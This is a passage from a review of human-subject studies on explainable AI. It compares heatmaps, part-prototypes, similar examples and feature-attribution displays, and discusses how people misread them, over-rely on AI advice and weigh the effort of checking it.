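On birds, people who saw ordinary neighbours rejected only 18.5% of the labels, although half were wrong. People who saw CHM-Corr's boxes rejected 33.7%. In one example, where the AI mistook a phoebe for an olive-sided flycatcher, all four people who saw ordinary neighbours accepted the label, and all three who saw CHM-Corr's boxes rejected it. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen suggest that ordinary neighbours mislead because the search picks images that look like the new one as a whole, whether or not the prediction is right. CHM-Corr's neighbours were more varied, and some boxes fell on uninformative background, which may have given people a reason to doubt the label.

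More rejections help when half of the labels are wrong, but real classifiers do better than that. These ones were right on about 85% of ordinary bird photographs. The last column below recalculates people's accuracy for an AI that is right 85% of the time, assuming that they would respond to right and wrong labels as they did in the study:

| Shown for bird photographs | AI right | AI wrong | Accuracy with half the labels wrong | Accuracy with 15% wrong |
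|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 89.9% | 41.2% | 65.5% | 82.6% |
| Ordinary neighbours | 96.3% | 33.2% | 64.8% | 86.8% |
| CHM-Corr neighbours with boxes | 86.0% | 53.5% | 69.7% | 81.1% |

The order reverses in ordinary use, because right labels are much more common there and the boxes lead people to reject more of them. People would do better than the AI's 85% only with ordinary neighbours. This assumes that people check just as carefully when they rarely meet an error, which may not be true. Still, the boxes are most valuable where missing an error does much more harm than rejecting a good prediction.

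The researchers also calculated what would happen if the AI labelled the images it was confident about and people judged only the rest. On ImageNet, this raised accuracy about 2.5 points above the AI's own whether people saw CHM-Corr's explanations or none, so the benefit came from dividing up the work.

### Prototypes made of image patches

Some image classifiers use small patches of training images, such as a typical wing or beak, as prototypes instead of whole images. One, ProtoPNet, learns ten patches for each bird species and predicts the species whose patches best match the new picture. It shows which region of the picture matched which patch, so its explanations also combine feature attribution with similar examples.

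*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested ProtoPNet, the related system ProtoTree, and two heatmap methods, including Grad-CAM, with nearly 1,000 participants. In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and rated how confident they were that the prediction was right. They found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. In another task, they saw four possible predictions for the same picture, each with an explanation but no class name, and chose the one they thought was right. They struggled with this, and in one case chose correctly only 40% of the time, where guessing would give 25%.

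Part of the problem was that people and the models disagreed about which patches looked alike, as in Liu and colleagues' tests with butterflies and moths. People still liked having explanations, and said they would give them up only for a model that was 6.2 to 10.9 percentage points more accurate.

These results do not show whether prototypes help in ordinary use, where people know what the AI has predicted and could compare it with their own view. Kim and colleagues removed the class names so that people had to rely on the explanations. They also simplified the prototype displays after pilot studies. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that the test hid the similarity scores and separated the prototypes by class, which is not how many of these models reach a prediction. It also argues that people's fine-grained ratings of vague qualities are unreliable.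 The first objection is hard to address, because a display of everything the model uses might be too complicated for most people to follow.

### Heatmaps in a factory and a radiology test

The best evidence for heatmaps comes from people doing tasks from their own jobs. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) asked 48 workers at a Siemens factory to check 200 pictures of circuit boards, 28 of which had a defect. All the workers saw a score from 0 to 100 for how likely each board was to be faultless, and some, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap of suspected defects.

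Heatmaps raised the workers' balanced accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%, slightly above the AI's 95.6%. Balanced accuracy averages accuracy on faultless boards and accuracy on defective ones, so the few defective boards count as much as the many faultless ones. Workers with heatmaps overruled 1.4% of the AI's correct predictions, compared with 6.5% for workers without them. They also overruled more of its mistakes, 96.9% compared with 86.4%, and took no longer. However, the AI's reported accuracy implies that it was wrong about only five of the 200 boards, so the figures for its mistakes are based on very few pictures.

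This task suited heatmaps unusually well because a defect is in one place, and these heatmaps marked where a board differed from a faultless one. All the workers also had a picture of a faultless board, as is usual at Siemens, so they could see what the marked part should look like. The heatmaps' success is therefore partly evidence for combining a heatmap with an example. This also fits Müller's review, in which saliency maps did better in every study that added information about what the model had detected, sometimes in the form of similar images.

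Expert knowledge seems to have contributed little to the effect. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the task with non-experts from Amazon Mechanical Turk, heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, compared with 7.7 points for factory workers.

In a second experiment, 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions without a reference picture in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which contained a lesion. Heatmaps raised their balanced accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8%, but in a different way than in the first experiment. Radiologists with heatmaps followed more of the AI's correct predictions (82.1% vs. 72.4%) and overruled fewer of its wrong ones (50.8% vs. 57.7%). Heatmaps made them more willing to agree with an AI that was usually right, but did not help them catch its errors. The AI was again wrong in only five cases, so the drop in overruling may be due to chance.

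The extra agreement was still useful because the heatmaps reduced false alarms. Without heatmaps, the radiologists reported many lesions that were not there. Both groups found 90.4% of the lesions, while the AI found only 71.4%, so the radiologists were right not to leave the decision to the AI.

### What a count of medical studies hides

Radiologists are among the people most likely to use image explanations at work. A review by Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, found 51 studies in which health professionals evaluated explanations. Of the 34 that explicitly measured effects on decisions, 23 reported a positive effect, six mixed effects, four no effect and one a negative effect.

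A count like this weights every study equally, however small or weak it is. The median study in the review had ten clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues rated 31 of the 51 studies at high risk of bias and eight at low risk.

The count also mixes the effect of the explanation with the effect of the AI. In one of the studies the review describes as positive, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with the prediction and a saliency map. The AI clearly helped, but the further gain of 0.8 points with the saliency map was not statistically significant. When the saliency map led the surgeons to change their decision, 31% of the changes were wrong.

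Heatmaps did no better in other studies with a low risk of bias. In an emergency department, 45 physicians treating real patients received an AI's predictions with Grad-CAM heatmaps and did not change their diagnoses. Among 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer, more detailed explanations lowered accuracy compared with the AI's advice alone.

Explanations can also do harm when the AI is wrong, even if the overall result is positive. Only six of the 51 studies explicitly tested whether explanations protected clinicians from wrong predictions. Two found that they did, two found negative effects, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the negative studies, ten clinicians followed the AI 86% of the time even on cases where its classification was deliberately wrong for the test. Ud Din and colleagues also describe an experiment with 92 radiologists, which they left out of their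 count because its explanations were designed by hand. In that experiment, heatmaps did not reduce overreliance, either alone or combined with numerical information.

Saliency maps may still be useful alongside other explanations. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 healthcare practitioners read chest X-rays with an AI's help. Written explanations led to significant overreliance on the AI. Adding saliency maps to the text reduced it, perhaps because the maps showed readers where to check what the text said.

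Ud Din and colleagues conclude that examples have more consistent benefits than heatmaps, but they found only 11 studies of examples, and several of those used invented counterfactual images instead of real past cases. The strongest of the 11 compared counterfactual images with two kinds of heatmap. Its 118 participants, who were not medical experts, understood and trusted the counterfactuals more. In a study that used similar past cases, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%, but the study had only 16 participants, too few to qualify for the review's low-risk group.

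## Perception, layout and information overload

An explanation on a doctor's screen can fail because it leaves out something the doctor needs, or because the doctor misreads what it contains. Experiments that only count correct decisions cannot separate these failures. Other studies have looked at what happens before the decision: how strong a highlighted feature appears, what people read first, what they conclude, and how much they can take in.

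### How important a highlighted word looks

Interfaces usually show attribution for text by shading words, with darker colours for higher scores. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people read the shading correctly. Fifty people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk each saw 150 short sentences from online reviews, shaded in red as if to explain an AI's reading of the review. After each sentence, they rated from 1 to 7 how important one word had been to the model.

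The scores behind the shading were random, so a perfect reader would have gone by colour alone. The researchers analysed the 7,500 ratings with a statistical model that estimates a separate curve for each possible influence:

perceived importance = f₁(colour) + f₂(word length) + f₃(sentence length) + … + adjustments for the individual participant and sentence

If only colour mattered, every curve except the first would be flat. Several were not:

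- Ratings rose with word length up to about eight letters and then fell. Schuff and colleagues suggest that they rose at first because a longer word has a larger coloured area.
- Words in longer sentences got lower ratings.
- The same shade of red looked less important when other words in the sentence were darker.
- Strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings whatever their shade, which suggests that people partly rated what would have mattered to them. One participant gave a red full stop only a 3 because they could not see why it would be important.

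Colour still had by far the strongest influence. The F statistic, which measures how clearly a curve departs from flat, was 729 for colour and 4.2 for word length. Schuff and colleagues report the word-length effect as a curve, not in rating points, but their German version of the study, with 25 people, gives some idea of how large such distortions can be. Words entirely in capitals scored 1.9 units higher than lower-case words (standard error 0.96) on the study's underlying scale, where one rating point was about 1.7 units. Capitals therefore added roughly one point out of seven, though the true effect could be close to zero or twice as large. A single initial capital added about a quarter of a point.

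The word-length effect also appeared in German, and again when 60 people saw real attribution scores instead of random ones. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, found it in sentences from Wikipedia, with random scores for 64 people and SHAP scores for 36. They also found that the shading of one word changes how important the next one looks. With random scores, a dark "New" could make "York" seem more important, because people read the two as one phrase, while unrelated neighbours made a word look less important by contrast. The pattern was different with SHAP scores, so a designer could not easily predict the distortion and correct for it.

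The study with 60 people also included a controlled comparison in which each participant saw 50 sentences with ordinary shading, 50 with corrected shading and 50 with a bar for each word in a separate area of the screen. The bars removed the word-length effect almost completely, since a long word no longer had more colour than a short one. For the corrected shading, software used the results of the first study to predict how people would misjudge each word, and lightened or darkened it to compensate. The correction stopped ratings from drifting over the session but replaced the word-length distortion with a different one that was just as bad. Most of the other distortions remained with both the bars and the corrected shading.

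Participants in these studies did not have to accept or reject advice, so the effect on decisions is unknown. It is probably small for users who only look for the darkest words, because colour dominated the ratings. Users are more likely to be affected if they dispute the exact size of a score, as a few participants did in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, or if they try to judge whether the positive and negative scores nearly cancel out.

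People do not always prefer the more accurate display. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (Carvallo, Parra and colleagues, 2025), five medical experts each sorted 200 research articles by type of study with an AI's help. The tool marked words in the abstract with background colour, darker or lighter text, or bars underneath to show the model's attention weights. Some researchers use these numbers inside a language model as attribution scores, while others consider them misleading. For systematic reviews, the experts rated the helpfulness of the marked words at 2.58 out of 5 with background colour and 1.75 with bars, the more accurate display. Bars also caused the most frustration. The model's stated probability scored above 4 with every display.

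This comparison was also controlled, but it included only five people and measured opinions instead of accuracy. Unlike the bars of Schuff and colleagues, these ran under the text, and a 200-word abstract would have up to 200 of them.

In *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, Zhao, Li and Berger (2023) asked people whether a Grad-CAM map matched an object in a photograph. They drew the maps as plain masks, contour lines or heatmaps, and the style significantly changed people's answers. People were also more willing to accept a map that covered too much than one that covered too little, so people might accept a map that spreads from a beagle onto the surrounding grass as a map of the beagle, even if the grass led to the prediction.

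### The same scores in different charts

The choice of chart for the same attribution scores can affect how clearly people see that a model is unfair. Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, tested this with 818 people recruited through Prolific. A model recommended for or against a loan based on age, education, occupation, weekly hours and sex. In a test set, it recommended loans for 24% of men and 1.4% of women.

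In the first part of the study, 438 people saw the same seven cases in one of six displays. Four of the displays showed attribution scores, and the researchers gave them identical values in the same order:

- LIME's bar chart
- the SHAP waterfall plot, in which bars lead step by step from the average output to the prediction
- the SHAP force plot, which puts the same contributions side by side in a single bar
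- a coloured table from a program called ELI5

The other two gave different information. Ceteris-paribus profiles are graphs of how the prediction would change if one feature changed and the rest stayed the same. Anchors are if-then rules that nearly always lead to the same prediction.

After each case, participants answered questions about what the model had done, whether it was fair and how far they trusted it. Higher numbers mean better understanding, more perceived unfairness and more reported trust:

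| Display | Understanding | Perceived unfairness | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME bar chart | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall plot | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force plot | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 table | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Ceteris-paribus profiles | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

The display significantly affected all three scores, but those tests covered all six displays together, so they do not establish that the four attribution charts differ from one another. The waterfall and force plots contain the same numbers, and the gap between their scores (12.6 against 15.0 for unfairness, 52.0 against 45.8 for trust) is suggestive at most. The scores for understanding are low in the last two rows because two of the three questions asked which features counted most and in which direction they pushed, which is what attribution charts show.

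People who understood the model better trusted it less (a correlation of −0.28), apparently because they noticed its unfairness. Lower trust is better calibrated when a model discriminates. A designer who judged these displays by trust alone would have picked the ceteris-paribus profiles, where people perceived the least unfairness.

Kaufman and colleagues then ran controlled experiments that changed one thing at a time. In one, a new group saw the ceteris-paribus profiles with each feature's contribution added as a number. Their understanding was 0.68 standard deviations higher than that of the group that saw the plain profiles, their perceived unfairness was 0.22 higher, and their trust was 0.26 lower. In another, all participants saw the same attribution display, but for some the model had been retrained to treat men and women, and older and younger people, more equally. Those participants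 perceived less unfairness (by 0.33 standard deviations) and trusted the model more (by 0.44).

The researchers report p-values below 0.001 for all of these effects, which is surprising for the smaller ones. With about 75 people in each group, a difference of 0.22 standard deviations would ordinarily give a p-value near 0.2. The reported values would fit an analysis that treated each person's seven answers as independent observations, which makes small effects look more certain than they are. The effect on understanding is large enough to be convincing either way.

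It is also unclear how much the charts helped people notice unfairness, because no group saw the recommendations alone. In one of the seven cases, a man and a woman who were identical apart from their sex received different recommendations, a problem anyone could see without an explanation. Self-interest affected trust much more than design did. Trust was 1.26 standard deviations higher when participants thought the model would give them a loan, or would be right to refuse them one.

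### Over the text or beside the case

Highlighting words in a text affects how people read it. In the think-aloud study, one participant complained that the coloured words made them "think less", even when those words were uninformative. Another said the screen encouraged them to "scan the pink, scan the blue" instead of reading more. The similar biographies, by contrast, appeared separately from the one being judged. Some participants formed a view of the case before looking at the examples, and some ignored the examples when they felt sure.

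A first impression that the AI has not influenced is useful because the user can compare it with the recommendation. But a user who ignores the examples cannot notice that the AI was wrong about both of them.

Participants made these remarks during the task, and the study did not test layout separately. The highlights and the examples differed in content as well as position. The study's results also suggest that overlaying colour on text was not the main problem with attribution. In the income task, the scores appeared as bars, which covered no text. When the AI was wrong, participants kept 6 of their 14 initially correct answers with the bars, almost the same proportion as the 7 of 17 they kept with highlighted biographies. If the overlay had caused most of the harm, participants should have kept a larger share with the bars, although the two tasks also differed in other ways.

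In the study by Carvallo and colleagues, five experts rated their mental effort at 37.2 out of 100 with background colour and 46.1 with plain text. That fits the remark about thinking less, although with so few people the difference could easily be due to chance. The ratings also don't show whether the colour saved the experts useful or useless reading. To find out, researchers would have to show the same scores over the text to one group and in a separate list to another, then count how many wrong recommendations each group rejected. Schuff and colleagues changed the layout in this way, but asked only how important the words looked.

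### Conclusions that the explanation does not support

Even people who read a chart correctly may conclude too much from it. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, measured how often this happens. They showed 200 people in Britain, most of them with little or no knowledge of machine learning, four explanations of simple models that predicted the risk of a disease:

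- a bar chart of how important each feature was to the model overall
- a map of how one person's prediction would change as two features varied
- a counterfactual, giving a small change that would alter the prediction
- the whole model, as an equation or a decision tree

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation contained the answer to only one of them. For example, the bar chart showed whether glucose was the most important feature, but not whether a higher body mass index and more insulin would raise the predicted risk, because its bars showed only the size of each feature's effect, not its direction.

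| Explanation | Correct about what it showed | Correct that it did not show something |
|---|---|---|
| Map of two features | 85% | about 24% |
| Bar chart of importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| Whole model | 50% | about 27% |

(The approximate figures follow from the regression estimates in the paper.)

On questions about missing information, people did worse than random guessing among the three answers (33%) with every explanation except the counterfactual. The two explanations that people understood best were also the two they over-interpreted most. With the bar chart, people who drew an unsupported conclusion were significantly more confident than those who recognised that they could not tell. The survey format may account for some of the over-interpretation, since respondents tend to assume that a question has an answer. On average, participants chose "cannot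 infer" for fewer than two of the eight questions, although it was correct for four.

The bar chart showed global importance. Local attributions, such as SHAP scores for a single applicant, normally show direction, so that mistake is less likely with them. The study did not include similar examples either, but one of its findings suggests how people might misread them. Participants tended to assume that the features in the two-feature map or the counterfactual were the model's most important ones, because those were the features they saw. A loan officer who notices that both nearest neighbours are self-employed could likewise conclude that self-employment decided the prediction, when the neighbours show only that the applicants had this in common.

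One possible remedy is to pair explanations so that each covers what the other leaves out. Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, propose choosing the second explanation by how much it adds:

IG(Y, X) = H(Y) − I(X; Y)

H(Y) is the amount of understandable information in the second explanation, Y, and I(X; Y) is how much of that information the first explanation, X, already contains. The overlap should be small, but without any, people will not see how the two explanations fit together. The paper suggests estimating H from factors such as length and the number of features, so the formula mostly gives structure to a designer's judgement. The proposal has some appeal for attribution and similar examples, since attribution shows what influenced this prediction and similar examples show what happened in comparable cases.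 But the researchers had not yet tested any pairs on users and warn that a complicated pair could make matters worse. In the bird experiment by Casolin and colleagues, people who saw heatmaps and similar photographs together were no more accurate than people who saw either alone.

### How much there is to read

Similar examples require much more reading than attribution when the data are in a table. If each loan application has eleven features, attribution adds eleven bars to the screen. Three similar examples add 33 values, or 39 if each example also shows the AI's prediction and the true outcome.

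The difference in effort is larger than the difference in count. All eleven bars are in the same unit, so the officer can quickly see which is longest and roughly how they balance. The 33 values are in years, dollars and job titles, and the officer has to compare each one with the present applicant's and then decide how much the difference matters. Texts are similar, because highlights add no words, whereas two neighbouring biographies roughly triple the reading. Photographs are the exception, because people can compare three birds in a few seconds.

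Explanations that take more reading can still lead to better decisions. Participants in the think-aloud study found examples more demanding but did better with them, partly because the most useful information was in a few labels that they could check quickly. A user short of time might do well to read only the AI's prediction and the outcome for each of the three neighbours, six items in all, and turn to the other 33 items if something looks wrong.

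Few experiments have varied only the number of features or examples. In *Comparables XAI*, a second example helped, but a third and fourth gave no clear further benefit. Xuan and colleagues' study of misreading cites an experiment by Bove and colleagues in which several counterfactual examples improved people's understanding and satisfaction. It also cites two studies in which showing people a transparent model helped less than expected, possibly because of information overload. Overload is an after-the-fact explanation, since neither study is described as having varied only the amount of information.

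Researchers also tend to keep their displays small, so they rarely test the conditions where overload would be worst. Xuan and colleagues used seven features, noting that this matches a classic estimate of how many items people can hold in mind at once. Kaufman and colleagues used five to keep the charts simple. These results may not apply to a bank that records thirty facts about each applicant.

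The third controlled experiment by Kaufman and colleagues comes closest to a test of clutter. Both groups saw an attribution chart of the same unfair model. The researchers simplified one group's chart by removing the axes, and gave the other group an added ceteris-paribus graph that appeared when the user pointed at a feature. People with the busier version perceived less unfairness, by 0.27 standard deviations, and reported slightly more trust, although they understood the model almost equally well. The extra detail may have distracted them from the role of sex in the decisions. But the graphs also added new information, which could itself have changed people's view of the model, and the effect is small enough that the doubts about the p-values apply here too.

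The most obvious way to reduce how much an officer has to read is to highlight where each neighbour differs from the present case, as Cau and Spano did in their loan experiment. If each of the three neighbours matched the applicant on six of the eleven features, the officer would have 15 values to consider instead of 33. But everyone who saw the examples saw them with highlights, so the experiment did not test the effect of highlighting.

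Highlighting could also mislead users about which features matter to the model. Cau and Spano's display marked every value that differed, whether or not the model gave it any weight. Users who assume that displayed features are important could easily assume the same about highlighted differences. A designer could avoid this by using attribution to mark only the differences that change the model's prediction.

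## Cognitive biases and the effort of checking

A loan officer who reads a chart correctly, and has time to study it, can still be wrong about whether to accept the advice. People use mental shortcuts, some of which lead to predictable errors called cognitive biases. Researchers have blamed several of these biases when people accept wrong advice that comes with an explanation. The evidence for some of them is thin, and part of what looks like bias may be a reasonable decision that checking is not worth the effort.

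### An explanation as a sign of competence

Users may treat the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent, without judging the explanation's content. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, suggest that people find it tiring to evaluate every explanation, so they form a general view of the AI and act on that. Any kind of explanation could have this effect. A chart of exact scores might have a stronger effect than a few similar cases because it looks more technical, but this is a conjecture.

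In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) tested several kinds of explanation on 220 American clinicians, most of them psychiatrists. The clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described in short texts. Experts had given each drug one point if it was a best choice for the patient, half a point if it was fair and none if it was a worst choice. Each clinician decided five cases alone and twelve with a recommendation from a simulated AI, which was wrong in four of the twelve. Some recommendations came with a feature attribution that highlighted four items in the patient's medical history, some with prescribing rules written by experts, and some with a placebo sentence saying that the advice was based on the patient's diagnosis codes.

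Without any advice, the clinicians' average score was 0.357. With advice, it was:

| Explanation | Advice wrong | Advice right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.298 | 0.394 |
| Placebo | 0.311 | 0.357 |
| Feature attribution | 0.262 | 0.397 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.327 | 0.390 |

Wrong advice with feature attribution led to significantly worse choices than no advice (average scores of 0.262 and 0.357, with half a point for a fair choice). Most of the drop came from the advice itself, since wrong advice with no explanation lowered the score to 0.298. The kinds of explanation did not differ significantly from one another, so the further drop with attribution could be due to chance.

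Clinicians who saw wrong advice with a placebo explanation (a sentence with no content) did slightly better than those who saw it with no explanation, and they did not rate the advice as more useful. This is evidence against the idea that any explanation makes an AI look competent.

*Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) used a different placebo, a bar chart of random scores. The 796 participants saw charts for two models that predicted Airbnb listing prices, and judged which model would be more accurate. People with random charts chose correctly 54.8% of the time, compared with 61.6% for people with SHAP scores. Charts of the real weights of two simple models did no better than random ones (50.9% and 54.2%).

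In the version of the task with more features, the placebo group, who saw charts of random scores, were right 60.2% of the time. The researchers suspect that these people picked the model with the lower error on the screen, which was the right answer in six of the ten trials. Without the placebo group, readers could have mistaken that 60% for a benefit of attribution. People shown SHAP scores did better in this version (69.5%) but hardly better than the placebo group in the other (52.6% against 49.5%). The experiment does not show that people trust an AI more when it offers a meaningless explanation, because nobody in it was deciding whether to follow advice.

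### Feeling that one understands

People often think they know how a bicycle or a crossbow works until someone asks them to explain it. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the same illusion in users of SHAP scores. They showed people a table of 16 loan requests with an AI's estimate of each one's default risk. Red shading marked values that raised the estimate, and blue marked values that lowered it.

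Forty people took part with a moderator present and 107 took part alone online. They explored the table, wrote down how they thought the AI worked, and answered eight questions about what it would predict for other requests. At each stage they rated their understanding from 1 to 7:

| Stage | With a moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without scores | – | 4.33 |
| After exploring the SHAP scores | 4.60 | 4.75 |
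| After writing an explanation | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After answering the questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After learning their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

By the end, 63% of the moderated group and 72% of the online group had lowered the rating they gave after exploring the scores. The lower ratings were justified, since the moderated group averaged only 2.85 correct answers out of eight and the online group 2.66, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. Writing an explanation made the moderated group less confident, and they spent longer on it than the online group, who stayed confident until they saw their results.

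Chromik and colleagues show that people overrate what they learn from SHAP scores, but not that the scores caused the overconfidence. The online participants already rated their understanding at 4.33 before they saw any scores, and everyone who took the test had seen them. Participants also made no loan decisions, so it is a conjecture that feeling informed leads people to accept bad advice. Similar examples might create the same feeling, because a past case is easy to follow, but the study did not test them.

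### Seeing what one already believes

Confirmation bias is the tendency to search for, interpret and remember information in ways that fit one's existing beliefs. Feature attribution can trigger it. For example, an officer who thinks that a stable job matters most might see a long bar next to "job", feel confirmed, and accept the recommendation without looking further. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022) describes a thought experiment about hiring, in which an AI attributes its prediction for one candidate to a PhD and its prediction for another to an online course certificate. A manager who values PhDs feels surer about the first candidate and hires that one, although the explanations are not evidence that a PhD matters more.

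Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz found in *Expl(AI)ned* (2021) that LIME scores changed how much weight people gave to different pieces of information. The scores also changed people's beliefs about which information was relevant, but unevenly, which they interpret as confirmation bias. In an experiment cited in *What's the Difference?* (2026), AI advice without any explanation had a similar effect, raising people's certainty more when it matched their first judgement.

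An explanation that contradicts a user's beliefs can also make the user's decisions worse. Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024), in *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*, ran a field experiment at a public employment service in the European Union, where counsellors must assess each newly unemployed person's risk of staying out of work for a year or more. From October 2019 to June 2020, 156 counsellors received a model's risk assessment and could replace it with their own. About half of them also saw the six features with the most relevant SHAP scores. Wan and colleagues later checked who had found work. Counsellors made worse decisions when the explanation included a feature that the model used in a way that conflicted with their own beliefs.

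Wan and colleagues think the conflict drew the counsellors' attention to one feature and away from the others. If so, disagreeing with a weight is a less reliable way to catch errors than it seems, because the user may focus on the disputed weight and neglect the rest of the case. The evidence comes from decisions counsellors made in their actual jobs, which is rare in this field. But the researchers assigned access to SHAP scores by job centre, and there were only six centres, so local differences may have contributed to the result.

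Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to whatever one saw first. A user who sees the AI's answer and its reasons before forming a view may adjust that answer slightly instead of thinking the problem through. Buçinca and colleagues cite earlier work in which people made better decisions when they chose before seeing the recommendation. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, however, deciding first increased overreliance. First impressions of the system can also act as an anchor. In an experiment in *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), users who saw the system's strengths early made significantly more errors because they trusted it too readily. None of these findings shows that attribution anchors people more strongly than examples do.

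### Counting neighbours, or remembering one

Similar examples invite different mistakes. The easiest way to use three neighbours is to count them as votes, and lend if at least two of them repaid. Suppose that 30% of applicants like the present one default and that the three neighbours are independent cases from the same group. The chance that at least two of them defaulted is

3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 21.6%

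An officer who followed the majority of the three cases would therefore refuse about a fifth of these applicants and decide correctly for about 0.784 × 0.7 + 0.216 × 0.3 = 61% of the whole group. Lending to everyone in the group would be correct 70% of the time. Three cases are too few to outweigh what the bank knows from its other records.

An officer may also be swayed by one memorable case, such as a borrower who lost his job a week after getting the loan. Under the same assumptions, 66% of applicants would have at least one neighbour who defaulted, and an officer who refused them all would be right only 44% of the time.

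It is mostly conjecture that people make either mistake. Cau and Spano expected vote-counting in their loan experiment but found no measurable effect of similar examples. The bird experiment by Casolin and colleagues is better evidence of vote-counting, since two photographs of a wrong species made people much more likely to expect the AI to name that species. The only hint that people judge by a single case comes from six decisions in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, in which one wrong neighbour seemed to put people off right advice. Those people may simply have preferred their own answer.

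### When checking is not worth the effort

People can accept wrong advice without any bias at all. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that users weigh the effort of checking against what they gain by being right. A simple version of this account is that people check when

(increase in the chance of being right) × (value of being right) > (effort of checking)

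Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time and checking always reveals the correct answer. Checking then raises the chance of being right by 20 percentage points. That is worth ten cents if a right answer earns 50 cents, but only a fifth of a cent if a right answer earns one cent, in which case a crowd worker can sensibly skip checking. An explanation changes this calculation only if checking with it takes less effort than working out the answer from scratch.

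Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account in five experiments with 731 people in total. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI, which was normally right 80% of the time, suggested an exit and drew its route there as an explanation. The route crossed a wall whenever the answer was wrong.

- The line did not measurably reduce overreliance in small or medium mazes, but it did in large ones (50 by 50 squares), where solving the maze alone took much more work.
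- When the explanation gave the same route in words ("left, up, right"), people accepted more wrong answers than with the line, and about as many as with no explanation.
- When the line turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw this version.
- People accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one earned 50 cents instead of one cent.

The result for written directions is also evidence against the competence account. If people took any explanation as a sign that the AI was competent, the directions should have made them accept more wrong answers than the suggestion alone did.

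Participants in ordinary experiments seem to save effort. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, analysed data from 283 people who judged whether students would drop out, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. Most of them also saw feature attribution, as highlights in the table, a bar chart or a text. In 44.8% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on this step. In one explanation, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of participants did not follow it.

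The hidden instruction was a hard test because it came with the easiest student, and the AI agreed with everyone's first answer. Across all cases, people spent only about half as long on their final answer when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. Spending less time is usually sensible when the AI agrees. But if the person and the AI have made the same mistake, the person can only discover it from the explanation, which people look at least when the AI agrees with them.

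When the AI disagreed with them, people who saw a bar chart or text explanation took more time and were much more likely to switch to its answer, but the extra time did not improve their judgement. Among people with no experience of AI who saw the text, 76.7% switched when the AI was right and 73.3% when it was wrong. Spillner and colleagues found these patterns in a post hoc analysis, and both percentages come from small subgroups.

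### Does the explanation make the answer easier to verify?

The line in the maze was useful because anyone could follow it and see whether it reached the exit. Fok and Weld (2023) argue more generally, in *In Search of Verifiability*, that an explanation leads to complementary performance only to the extent that it lets people verify the answer. How the model reached the answer matters much less for a single decision.

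Explanations in the same format can differ in whether they let people verify the AI's answer. If an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the encyclopedia sentence that gives his birthplace, the reader can confirm the answer at once. If an AI judges a film review to be positive and highlights praise for the special effects, the highlights may accurately reflect what the model did, but the reviewer may still have hated the film. The reader has to read the whole review to check.

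Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies. In the five where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, people and AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the others, they did not. In the remaining three they did, but they also did so when people saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence. The review summarizes past studies well, but it is a weak test of the rule because Fok and Weld could see the results when they judged which explanations allowed verification.

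Feature attribution usually doesn't satisfy the rule, because the scores can look reasonable when the AI is wrong and odd when it is right. Fok and Weld add that even users who accept a correct answer despite odd scores save no time, because they still have to solve the problem from scratch.

The rule also fits the main success of heatmaps, which came in a factory study by Senoner and colleagues. There, a heatmap let workers glance at one place on a circuit board instead of searching the whole board.

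Similar examples let users do some checking when the answer is visible, as with birds whose colours differ. Fok and Weld offer an untested hypothesis about an AI that claims one of a maze's three exits is the nearest. Showing only the path to that exit would prove little, but showing the paths to all three would let the user compare them. The same reasoning supports showing a mushroom picker a photograph of each likely species.

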